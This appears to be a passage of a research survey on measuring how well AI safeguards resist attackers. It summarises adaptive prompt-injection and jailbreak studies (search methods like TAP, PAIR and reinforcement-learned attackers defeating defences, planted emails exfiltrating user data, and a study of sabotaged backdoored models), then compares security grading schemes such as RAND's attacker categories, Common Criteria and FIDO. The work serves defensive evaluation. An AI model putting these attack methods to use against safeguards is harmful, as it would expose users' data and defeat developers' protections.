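In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that language model researchers had forgotten these lessons. Most were testing new defences against fixed lists of old jailbreaks or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr's group chose 12 defences of four kinds and attacked them again.

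Three of the defences work through prompts. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised prompt that discourages harmful answers. Three others, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

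The team also used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, but only against RPO, because gradient methods are still unreliable on text. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It made five attempts per session over 32 sessions for each target, and the team updated its weights according to how well it did. The team also gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the best attempts so far, for up to 800 queries per target. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

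Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on a static test, but the search reached 96%. The reinforcement learner succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, but the learner got past the defence every time.

For the other defences, the team ran a standard static attack and the adaptive search on the same tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing office work. The figures are the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded.

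| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (some tasks excluded) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
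| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested one of these products with that attack would have seen a perfect score, but could not have told whether the product contributed to it.

The adaptive results vary more than the headline suggests. PIGuard limited the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence, lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That drop may be partly luck, because the search was run only once per task and its results varied a lot between runs.

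Human attackers did best. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the competitors and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while the competitors together succeeded on all of them. Three competitors tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The organisers didn't tell competitors whether a defence was present, but competitors could watch the agent's actions as it worked, so they adapted to the behaviour they saw rather than to the defence's design.

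Of the competitors' individual submissions, however, 11.1% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without MELON, compared with 0.4% with it. The protection varied across the six models, and for one of them the success rate rose slightly.

The study excluded defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. These designs suit fewer tasks, but because they were left out, "12 out of 12" applies only to defences that let untrusted material influence the agent's next step. The team tested each defence using the procedure in its original paper, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers sometimes learned to get high scores from the automatic scorer without achieving anything, for example by repeating a target phrase, so the researchers checked the successful attacks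 by hand.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Gemini as an agent that can read and send email or edit a calendar. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack counts as a success only if the model calls a function that passes on the user's private data, such as a passport number.

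The attacker doesn't know the data or the earlier conversation, so one planted text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 conversations, used some of them to search for an effective text, and tested the best text on 500 conversations they had held back.

Three attacks searched for texts that would trigger the forbidden action. In the first, one language model proposed texts and another criticised them. The second added random fragments and kept those that made the action more likely. The third, TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning"), grew a branching set of candidates and dropped the weak ones. A fourth attack rewrote earlier successful texts into thousands of variants, mainly to supply training data.

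Shi and colleagues had to give TAP a new objective for prompt injection. The original version has a judge model rate how harmful an answer is, so the search can build on partial successes. A prompt injection either triggers the forbidden call the attacker wants or doesn't, so they instead measured how many edits separated the model's output from that call. A call with the wrong contents therefore scored better than an unrelated answer.

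In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. TAP had a success rate close to 100% in nearly every scenario. The tests covered the model alone, without the further protections in the public product.

The team then tested published defences and found that many that did well on its static test set failed after small changes to the attack. It also found that more capable models aren't always safer, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's. If a model fails to carry out a planted instruction because it can't do the task, that failure shouldn't count as evidence of security.

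Shi and colleagues are more hopeful about training on attacks than the results for MetaSecAlign and StruQ would suggest. They trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from their own searches, and report that it became harder to attack without noticeably losing ability elsewhere. They don't consider this training enough, because nobody can list every possible attack, so they also recommend defences at several layers of the system. Their caution was justified, as a few months later the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. That search was easier, however, because it could use a new text for each task, while Shi and colleagues had to find one that worked across conversations.

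In their last lesson, on which attacks to test, they concentrate on texts that an attacker can prepare once and send to many people, because these take little effort to use and are therefore likely to appear.

### Four families of attack on two Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) found obfuscation almost useless against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but also tested stronger methods. The study started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In three of the four attack families, the attacker was an open model without refusal training that could see only the text the Claude models returned.

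TAP searched a tree of prompts up to three levels deep. PAIR ("prompt automatic iterative refinement") rewrote a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. PAP ("persuasive adversarial prompts") rephrased each request once to make it more persuasive, without using feedback. The static family applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play.

In the revised version of the study, an attempt counts as a success if at least four of five judge models rate the answer harmful. The success rates are shares of attempts.

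| Attack family | Responds to the model's answers? | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR, partial coverage) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Persuasive rephrasing (PAP) | No | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% |

These success rates depend heavily on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. The first version of the study used three judges and required two to agree, which put TAP's success rate against Opus 4.8 at 11.51%. With five judges, the rate for TAP and PAP together against Opus 4.8 ranges from 10.39% if one judge is enough to 1.37% if all five must agree.

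The gap between tree search and fixed disguises is also smaller than it looks, because a whole tree search counts as one attempt while each of the six disguises counts separately. If every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the fixed disguises would together have succeeded on about 1% of requests against Opus 4.8. Tree search would still be at least eight times as effective per request, compared with fifty times per attempt.

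Not all of that advantage comes from feedback. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, before the attacker had seen any answer. A capable attacking model could often find a good framing straight away.

Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 does better under tree search mostly because it declines more often. This still hinders attackers, since an empty response contains no harmful help. But Fable 5's 9.74% rate suggests how often TAP might succeed if attackers learned which prompts avoid the empty responses.

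Both adaptive attacks were general-purpose programs with modest budgets, and Franco didn't design them around Anthropic's safeguards. They adapted to each refusal but not to the defence as a whole. Nasr and colleagues criticise this use of TAP in others' evaluations. A team that studied these safeguards for months could well do better than 5%.

### When an attack fails

A weakness of adaptive evaluation is that its result depends on who designs the attack, because there is no fixed recipe. No single strategy would have broken all 13 of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. The 2025 experiments weaken that conclusion, because a language model that had read about a defence did much of the work of tailoring attacks to it. The result still depends on the attacker's skill, as the variation among the human competitors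 shows.

A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the tester is weak. Most of the 13 defences had withstood attacks by the researchers who built them, but each time because the attack was flawed. Carlini and colleagues think this mistake is easy to make, since people who have spent months building a defence readily believe that it works.

Adaptive testing also makes results harder to compare. Franco changed the attacking model between testing Claude Fable 5 and its next point release, so some of the rise in the success of persuasive rephrasing may come from a better attacker. Franco maintains that the success rate rose but treats the exact size of the increase as uncertain. A static test would have avoided this problem, and a critic could fairly say that adaptive testing gives a less misleading number at the expense of reproducibility.

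A report can describe every attack the testers tried, including those that failed, along with the settings, the access and the time or number of queries used. This helps readers judge how much a failure to break the defence means. Releasing the defence also helps, because other testers then don't have to rebuild it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences of 2018 as attacking them.

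When an attack search stops improving, the remaining tasks may still be vulnerable. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but people succeeded on tasks where it had failed. The search was limited by the attacks it could generate rather than by the number of queries.

Using several teams makes the result less dependent on any one of them, provided that the evaluator combines their results goal by goal. Let s(a, x) be 1 if team a achieves goal x, and 0 otherwise. The combined rate is the average over goals of the best result any team got, and it can never be lower than the best single team's rate:

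meanₓ maxₐ s(a, x) ≥ maxₐ meanₓ s(a, x).

Two teams that each achieve half of the goals have a combined success rate of 50% if they succeed on the same goals, and 100% if they succeed on different ones. The human competitors together beat their best individual because some of them achieved goals that the best individual missed. Adding a team can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so the evaluator has to state how many teams took part.

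However many teams take part, the measured rate is only a lower bound on the system's vulnerability. The bound is more informative if the same testers have recently broken something comparable. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately flawed system to see whether the attack finds the flaw.

Lower bounds are a poor basis for ranking systems, because one may be much further below the true value than the other. Using the same attack on both systems doesn't solve this, because an attack designed around one system's safeguards may be poorly suited to the other. A fairer comparison uses the same team, access and attack budget for both systems, and lets the team design a different attack for each. The order of testing then matters too, because the team will have learned something from the first system before it tests the second.

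## How security engineers grade attackers

Engineers in other fields of security sort attackers by skill and resources, and four of their schemes offer precedents for AI evaluators. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the operations that might steal an AI model. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, grades individual attacks. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems grade the protection a plant needs. Laboratories that test face and fingerprint recognition grade the fakes they use and measure how often each kind works.

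### RAND's five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how AI developers can prevent theft of their models' weights. It defines five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind an operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
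| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
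| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades |

RAND treats the categories as thresholds on a continuous scale, and each category includes all the capabilities of those below it. Names such as "amateur attempts" are illustrative, and the full definition takes precedence over them.

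Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying only that someone could plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most OC5 operations.

To work out what each level requires, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then generally assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest level at which the attack scored above 1 for the matching attacker. Eight attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals can leave out the defences specific to those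 eight.

Higher levels also require more demanding testing. SL2 calls for outside reviews, while SL3 calls for testing by a well-funded elite team with access to the system's design and code.

RAND's scheme covers only theft. It explicitly excludes misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, so a developer at SL3 may still have a model that anyone can jailbreak. Grading attackers for misuse therefore requires separate definitions. The levels also rest on expert judgement rather than measured break-ins, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

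*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker categories to the technical know-how behind AI models. This new target required adding six attacks and having experts rate the feasibility of every attack again. The experts considered several attacks, including the use of exposed passwords, feasible even for OC1, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The same attacker can therefore threaten one asset much more than another, and an organisation may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its know-how.

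### Common Criteria: points for effort

Under the Common Criteria (2022), a laboratory checks whether a product, such as a smartcard or a firewall, resists attackers up to a stated strength. When the evaluators find a possible attack, they estimate how much effort it needs by adding up points for five factors:

attack potential = elapsed time + expertise + knowledge of the product + window of opportunity + equipment.

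The evaluation method gives these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
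| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The manufacturer shares "restricted" information with partners under a confidentiality agreement, keeps "sensitive" information within certain teams, and limits "critical" information to a few individuals. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up.

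The total falls into one of five bands. A product passes at a given assurance level if every working attack requires more effort than attackers at that level can make.

| Points needed for the easiest working attack | Attack potential required | Highest assurance level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 (resists Basic attackers) |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 (resists Enhanced-Basic) |
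| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 (resists Moderate) |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 (resists High) |

AVA_VAN is the scheme's code for vulnerability analysis. A lower level, AVA_VAN.1, also assumes Basic attackers but requires less work from the evaluator.

Take an invented electronic lock for a safe. An evaluator finds that the lock's power consumption reveals the code. Working out and carrying out the attack takes three weeks (4 points) and an expert in electronics (6). The expert also needs a service manual that the manufacturer gives only to dealers, under a confidentiality agreement (3), a few hours with two locks (1), and measuring equipment that few people own but anyone could buy (4). The total is

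4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18,

which is in the Moderate band. If this is the easiest attack, the lock passes at AVA_VAN.3, because an Enhanced-Basic attacker couldn't carry it out. It fails at AVA_VAN.4, where it has to resist a Moderate attacker.

The manufacturer could fix the lock or stop giving the manual to dealers. If only certain internal teams had the manual, the knowledge score would rise from 3 to 7 and the total to 22, and the unchanged lock would pass at AVA_VAN.4. Unlike Kerckhoffs's principle, the Common Criteria give credit for a secret design, because secrecy makes attackers work harder. But if someone leaked the manual, the knowledge score would fall to 0 and the total to 15, and the lock would again be vulnerable to a Moderate attacker.

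The scheme also requires evaluators to search more thoroughly for attacks when the claim is resistance to stronger attackers. At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators rely on general experience and common public sources of known flaws. From AVA_VAN.3, they must also search conference papers and university theses. At the top two levels, they must examine all the design documents according to a plan set in advance.

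The basic verdict is pass or fail, but evaluators also record some attacks that were too hard for the assumed attacker. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, which sets out the practice of Sweden's certification body, they need to report only attacks one band above that attacker's potential. An AVA_VAN.2 evaluation report therefore lists known attacks that need Enhanced-Basic potential, but it may omit harder ones.

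### IEC 62443: levels for industrial plants

The IEC 62443 standards cover the systems that run factories, power grids and waterworks. They define four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* also lists an SL 0, for systems that need no protection.

| Level | Protects against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
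|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

These levels are unrelated to RAND's, despite the shared abbreviation.

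Different parts of a plant can have different levels. According to the IEC, the standards body that publishes the series, engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment grouped by risk, joined by "conduits" that carry communication between them. They assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target level for it, and look up the technical requirements for that level, which the standards sort into seven groups.

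The security company SEQRED distinguishes three security levels (SLs): the target, the level a manufacturer declares for a product, and the level the running system achieves, which someone has to verify on site. SEQRED's *IEC 62443* gives building management as a typical use of SL 1, energy and water supply as uses of SL 3, and nuclear and military systems as uses of SL 4. A component that can meet SL 3 may sit in a zone that achieves only SL 1, for instance if the operator never turns on the relevant features. AI developers face a similar problem when testers attack a model alone but users reach it through a product with more or fewer safeguards.

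The scheme is useful because the owner decides which attacker each part of the plant should withstand before choosing its defences. But it doesn't define words such as "low" and "moderate" with numbers, so two engineers can agree on the level and still have different attackers in mind. RAND's definitions are easier to dispute because they state a budget and a number of people.

Motivation is also an awkward criterion for a test, because a laboratory can hire testers with specific skills and give them a fixed budget but can't easily reproduce a saboteur's motivation. The levels assume that all four factors rise together, so a highly motivated person with generic skills and little money doesn't clearly fit any level.

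The ISA Security Compliance Institute, which runs a certification programme based on the standards, recommends SL 2 as the minimum in *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), because SL 1 protects only against casual or coincidental access and misuse. SL 1 certification therefore gives buyers no assurance that a product will resist someone who is trying to break in. Similarly, testing a chatbot only with direct requests doesn't show whether it would resist someone trying to get around its safeguards.

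### Fake faces and fingerprints

Biometric testing is the closest precedent for AI evaluations, because the system under test usually depends on machine learning and makes errors at a measurable rate. A phone with face unlock will sometimes accept another person's face or a picture of its owner. Showing the sensor a fake, such as a picture, is called a presentation attack. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 describes how to test for these attacks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, uses ISO/IEC 30107 to certify products.

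FIDO sorts the fakes used to fool biometric checks into three levels, based mainly on the time, expertise and equipment needed to make them, according to *Liveness Detection Certification, FIDO Certification and PAD Evaluations* (2020) by BioID, a company that sells face recognition. Level A, the easiest, includes a printed photo of the owner or a photo shown on a phone. An appendix to the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) calls these grades "attack potential levels", the same term the Common Criteria use for effort.

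The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set out the current test. An accredited laboratory recruits 15 people and attacks the product with six kinds of Level A fake and eight kinds of Level B fake. A kind, or "species", covers fakes made by the same production method. For each one the laboratory calculates the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

IAPAR = accepted fake presentations ÷ all fake presentations × 100%.

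For a component that unlocks a device, each kind of fake may succeed in at most 15% of attempts for the basic certificate and 7% for the stricter one. The limits are the same for Levels A and B, so a product gets no extra allowance for fakes that are harder to make. The manufacturer chooses how strict the matching is but cannot change that setting during the test. Otherwise it could use a strict setting against fakes and a lenient one when measuring how often the product rejects its real owner.

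The FIDO test covers the whole system. It checks whether the product recognises the enrolled person as well as whether it resists attacks, according to *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) by the testing laboratory iBeta. To succeed, a fake must get past the product's detector for fakes and also be accepted as that person.

FIDO also measures how often the product accepts a stranger who does not try to imitate the owner. The strictest certificate allows this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 transactions. A product could therefore meet both limits while accepting some fakes 700 times as often as it accepts strangers. The FIDO Alliance notes that the rate for strangers provides no information about a dedicated attack.

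For products that verify identity remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document, FIDO adds a second limit. Each kind of fake may succeed at most 7% of the time, and fewer than 4% of all fake presentations may succeed. The limit on each kind catches a single serious weakness that an average would hide. Suppose a laboratory uses each of the 14 kinds equally often, and one works half the time while the other 13 never work. The overall rate is 50% ÷ 14, or about 3.6%, but the product fails because one kind is far above 7%. The overall limit catches products with many moderate weaknesses. If all 14 kinds work 6% of the time, the product passes the limit for each kind but fails overall.

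These tests still leave gaps. FIDO requires fakes only from Levels A and B, so a certificate doesn't show whether a product can detect the most difficult fakes that BioID describes. The laboratory uses established kinds of fake, so the test is closer to a set of static attacks than to an adaptive search for weaknesses in one product. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a forged video directly into the system. For remote identity checks, the manufacturer must document its protections against this, but the laboratory only has to check the documents, not attempt the attack.

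FIDO's certificate for components that unlock devices also leaves out some detail from the test. The laboratory must document how often the product accepts each kind of fake, but the certificate shows the level achieved and the limit for that level. A buyer can't tell from these whether the product accepted 0% of the fakes or just under 7%. ISO testing has a more detailed measure. A list of the standard's terms on nlfnorm.cz includes an accept rate "at the given attack potential", which is very close to an attack success rate for each attacker level.

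### The attacker, the attack and the defence

The schemes attach their grades to different things and use them for different decisions.

| Scheme | What gets the grade | How people use it | Does it produce a success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | The attacker's operation | To choose security measures | No |
| Common Criteria | The attack | To pass or fail a product | No |
| IEC 62443 | The required protection | To choose requirements for each zone | No |
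| FIDO | The kind of fake | To choose the attacks and set limits on their success | Yes |

Grading attackers helps organisations plan, because they usually start by deciding whom to defend against. A developer can decide that it needs protection from criminal groups before it knows which attacks they will use. But testers can't use a real criminal group in their tests, so someone has to judge which attacks such a group could carry out. RAND's experts made these judgements in their feasibility scores, and readers who disagree with a score will also disagree with the defences based on it.

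Grading the attack avoids some of this guesswork, because the evaluator can record the hours and equipment used. But someone must still work out which attackers could carry it out. The lock's buyer can't do much with a score of eighteen points without knowing whether likely burglars have that much time and expertise. Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes the security specification chooses the attacker based on a separate risk assessment.

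Grading the defence is simplest for buyers, since a product either meets the requirements for SL 3 or doesn't. But it provides the weakest evidence of how the product would hold up against attacks, because a product can have every required feature and still contain a flaw that nobody has looked for.

For AI safeguards, FIDO's test is the best starting point, because a jailbreak, like a printed photo, may work on some attempts and fail on others. The Common Criteria's pass or fail suits a lock, which fails if there is one reliable way in, but it would be a poor fit for a chatbot whose safeguards fail 1% of the time against one attacker and 60% against another. FIDO's short catalogue of fakes would also be a poor fit, because rewording a jailbreak is far easier than inventing a new way to make a mask.

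### Scorers who disagree

Small disagreements between evaluators can change a Common Criteria verdict. Suppose a second evaluator thinks a proficient attacker could carry out the attack on the safe lock, which lowers the expertise score from 6 to 3. The evaluator also finds the service manual on a public website, which lowers the knowledge score from 3 to 0. Each score has moved by one step, but the total has fallen from 18 to 12. That puts the attack in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the lock no longer passes at AVA_VAN.3.

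Evaluators reduce this problem by sharing examples. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes scoring guidance that includes sample attacks and advice on rating them correctly. Separate ENISA guidance, such as *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers other kinds of hardware. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms that, even at the highest level, evaluators may need to calculate a score only when they doubt whether the assumed attacker could succeed.

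RAND's experts also disagreed. Their estimates varied much more for the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, whose operations are often secret, than for OC1 to OC3. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. It disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible for a category of attacker that had already carried it out. The published scores are rough averages, so those for the lower categories deserve more confidence than those for the higher ones.

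### Adding unlike quantities

The Common Criteria adds up points for separate factors, so very different attackers can get the same score. A layman who needs more than six months, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 19. A team of experts from several fields who succeed within a day using critical knowledge, meaning information known to only a few employees, also scores 19 (8 for expertise plus 11 for knowledge). Better control of internal documents might stop the team but would not affect the layman. The point values, such as 11 for critical knowledge and 4 for a month's work, are also conventions.

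The points are a convention that lets laboratories reach comparable verdicts. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats an attack scoring 18 as twice as hard as one scoring 9. The scheme also lets writers of a security specification state the factors separately, for example by assuming experts with specialised equipment, instead of naming a single band.

RAND also reduces several factors to one scale, though it doesn't add points. The problem with using one scale is clearest in OC3, which combines ten outside professionals with a single insider who has far less money but can already get into the building. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, so OC3 is partly a grade of the defence. The necessary measures only partly overlap. RAND accepts the simplification so that companies and policymakers can roughly compare threats, and it states each category's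 assumptions so that readers can adjust them.

A single score also doesn't show how easily attackers can repeat an attack. A burglar who needs three weeks for each lock can attack only occasionally, but if those three weeks produce a method that opens any lock of that model in minutes, every owner is at risk. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, lists the scaling of attacks as a concern for connected devices, for which it considers remote attacks much more important than physical ones. It also notes that existing methods don't really cover attacks made of several parts.

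Smartcard evaluators partly solve the problem of repetition by scoring each attack twice, once for finding it and once for using it. In the smartcard table that GlobalPlatform summarises, time can add up to 6 points for finding the attack and 10 for using it, so an attack that is slow to discover but quick to repeat scores lower than one that is slow every time. RAND objects to judging attacks by their cost for a related reason. A state can reuse tools it has already built, so the full cost of one attack may greatly overstate the cost of the next.

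### Grades that age

A Common Criteria score can fall without any change to the product. If someone starts selling a device that opens the invented lock automatically, the attack may take a layman less than a day. Even if the device counts as specialised equipment, the total drops from 18 to 5, which puts the attack within reach of a Basic attacker. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators certifying a system built from products that have already passed may rely on the earlier analysis of publicly known weaknesses, but they must look again if new technology has clearly made one of those weaknesses easier to exploit.

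RAND defines its categories by attackers' resources, such as ten professionals with $1 million, but attackers with the same resources may be able to do more each year. RAND's feasibility scores describe conditions at the time, and RAND expected the benchmarks to need correction. Attackers in the lowest categories may already be more capable. RAND researchers report that AI agents available in April 2026 put offensive hacking within reach of far more people than the language models of 2025 did, even without special expertise (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). An amateur with several days and $1,000 still belongs in OC1, but defences chosen for the OC1 of 2024 may no longer be enough.

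FIDO requires periodic reviews and has often changed its test. In 2018, it required a product to stay below 20% on only five of six kinds of Level A fake and three of four kinds of Level B fake, with a limit of 50% for every kind. By 2021, it had introduced the present limits of 15% and 7% and increased the Level B kinds to eight. In 2023, it added deepfake videos to both levels. Certificates from 2018 and 2025 may both mention Level B even though the products passed different tests, so a buyer needs to know the version of the requirements as well as the level.

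## Defining attacker levels for AI systems

Someone misusing a chatbot may need none of the technical skills described in the RAND and Common Criteria schemes, but they do need a way to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. Attackers of AI systems therefore differ in ways those schemes don't cover.

### Five dimensions

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The taxonomy is mainly for developers who publish their models' weights, which may be why it omits access to the model and knowledge of its safeguards. Both matter a great deal for a hosted model, where attackers differ on five main dimensions.

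Zhang's scale of skill at manipulating models starts with people who type prompts into an existing service. Higher tiers cover people who run their own copy of a model, build software around it or change its weights, and the top tier is for people who invent new methods. Zhang recommends matching the test to the tier, for example by using prompt-based jailbreaks for the lowest and adding fine-tuning and automated prompt optimisation for the second highest.

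Expertise in the harmful domain is what the attacker knows about biology, chemistry or hacking without the model's help. Some of this knowledge is explicit, and people can learn it from a textbook. The rest is tacit, such as laboratory technique, which people learn through practice. Research on past weapons programmes found that a lack of tacit knowledge held them back.

Knowledge of the defence can range from nothing to the full design, which made Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON more successful.

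Access determines what the attacker can change. A chat user controls only their own messages. An API customer can usually set the system message too, and some providers let customers write the opening of the model's answer. A fine-tuning service lets customers train the model on their own examples. Someone who has the weights can change anything without the developer seeing it.

Persistence is how long an attacker keeps trying and how much they learn from each failure. Zhang's scale runs from less than a day to more than six months.

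### A biologist and a jailbreaker

Suppose two people want the same dangerous procedure from a hosted model. One has a doctorate in microbiology but has never tried to jailbreak a model. The other can get past most models' refusals in an afternoon but knows no biology.

The biologist needs only a few missing details, can ask for them in questions that look like ordinary laboratory work, and will notice a wrong answer. But if the model refuses, they don't know what to try next. The jailbreaker can get an answer but may not know which questions to ask, or whether the answer would work. A filter that recognises common jailbreak formats might stop the jailbreaker, but it wouldn't catch the biologist's questions. If an evaluator called both "moderately skilled", the result wouldn't show which safeguards work against which person.

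*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) shows how much domain knowledge can matter once an attacker has removed a model's refusals. Russinovich trained open-weight models to behave normally until someone removes their refusals, and then to give plausible answers with a critical error. One simulated attacker removed the refusals from a copy of Qwen3-14B, asked it each question 64 times, and combined the most common details. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts. An attacker who could perfectly recognise correct details among the answers would have got a fully correct procedure for 41.7%. Both had removed the refusals, so the difference comes from being able to check the answers. A real biologist would probably do worse than the perfect checker.

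Evaluators can also design a test so that jailbreaking skill doesn't affect the results. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. Nobody needed to jailbreak that version, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people with different levels of expertise. This design doesn't measure how well the model's safeguards work.

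Companies' safety policies mostly classify attackers by domain expertise. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while Microsoft refers to experts with PhD-level education. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe a particular attacker. A "novice" in these policies is usually a novice in biology or chemistry, who may still be excellent at jailbreaking or know where to copy a jailbreak.

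Some evaluators define this novice more precisely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, includes sample wording for a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for recruits in each domain. The maximum matters because one unusually knowledgeable participant could make the whole group look more capable.

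Even with written definitions, people can place the same attacker at different levels. Zhang's two worked examples, which resemble the biologist and the jailbreaker, are a radicalised microbiology graduate and a five-person criminal group that is good with AI but knows little about its targets. In the text, the graduate has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer chat services, but their score puts them in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The group's AI fluency is described as "intermediate" in the text but scored as "advanced". A tester who recruited from the text would choose different people from one who recruited from the scores.

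### When one attacker is stronger than another

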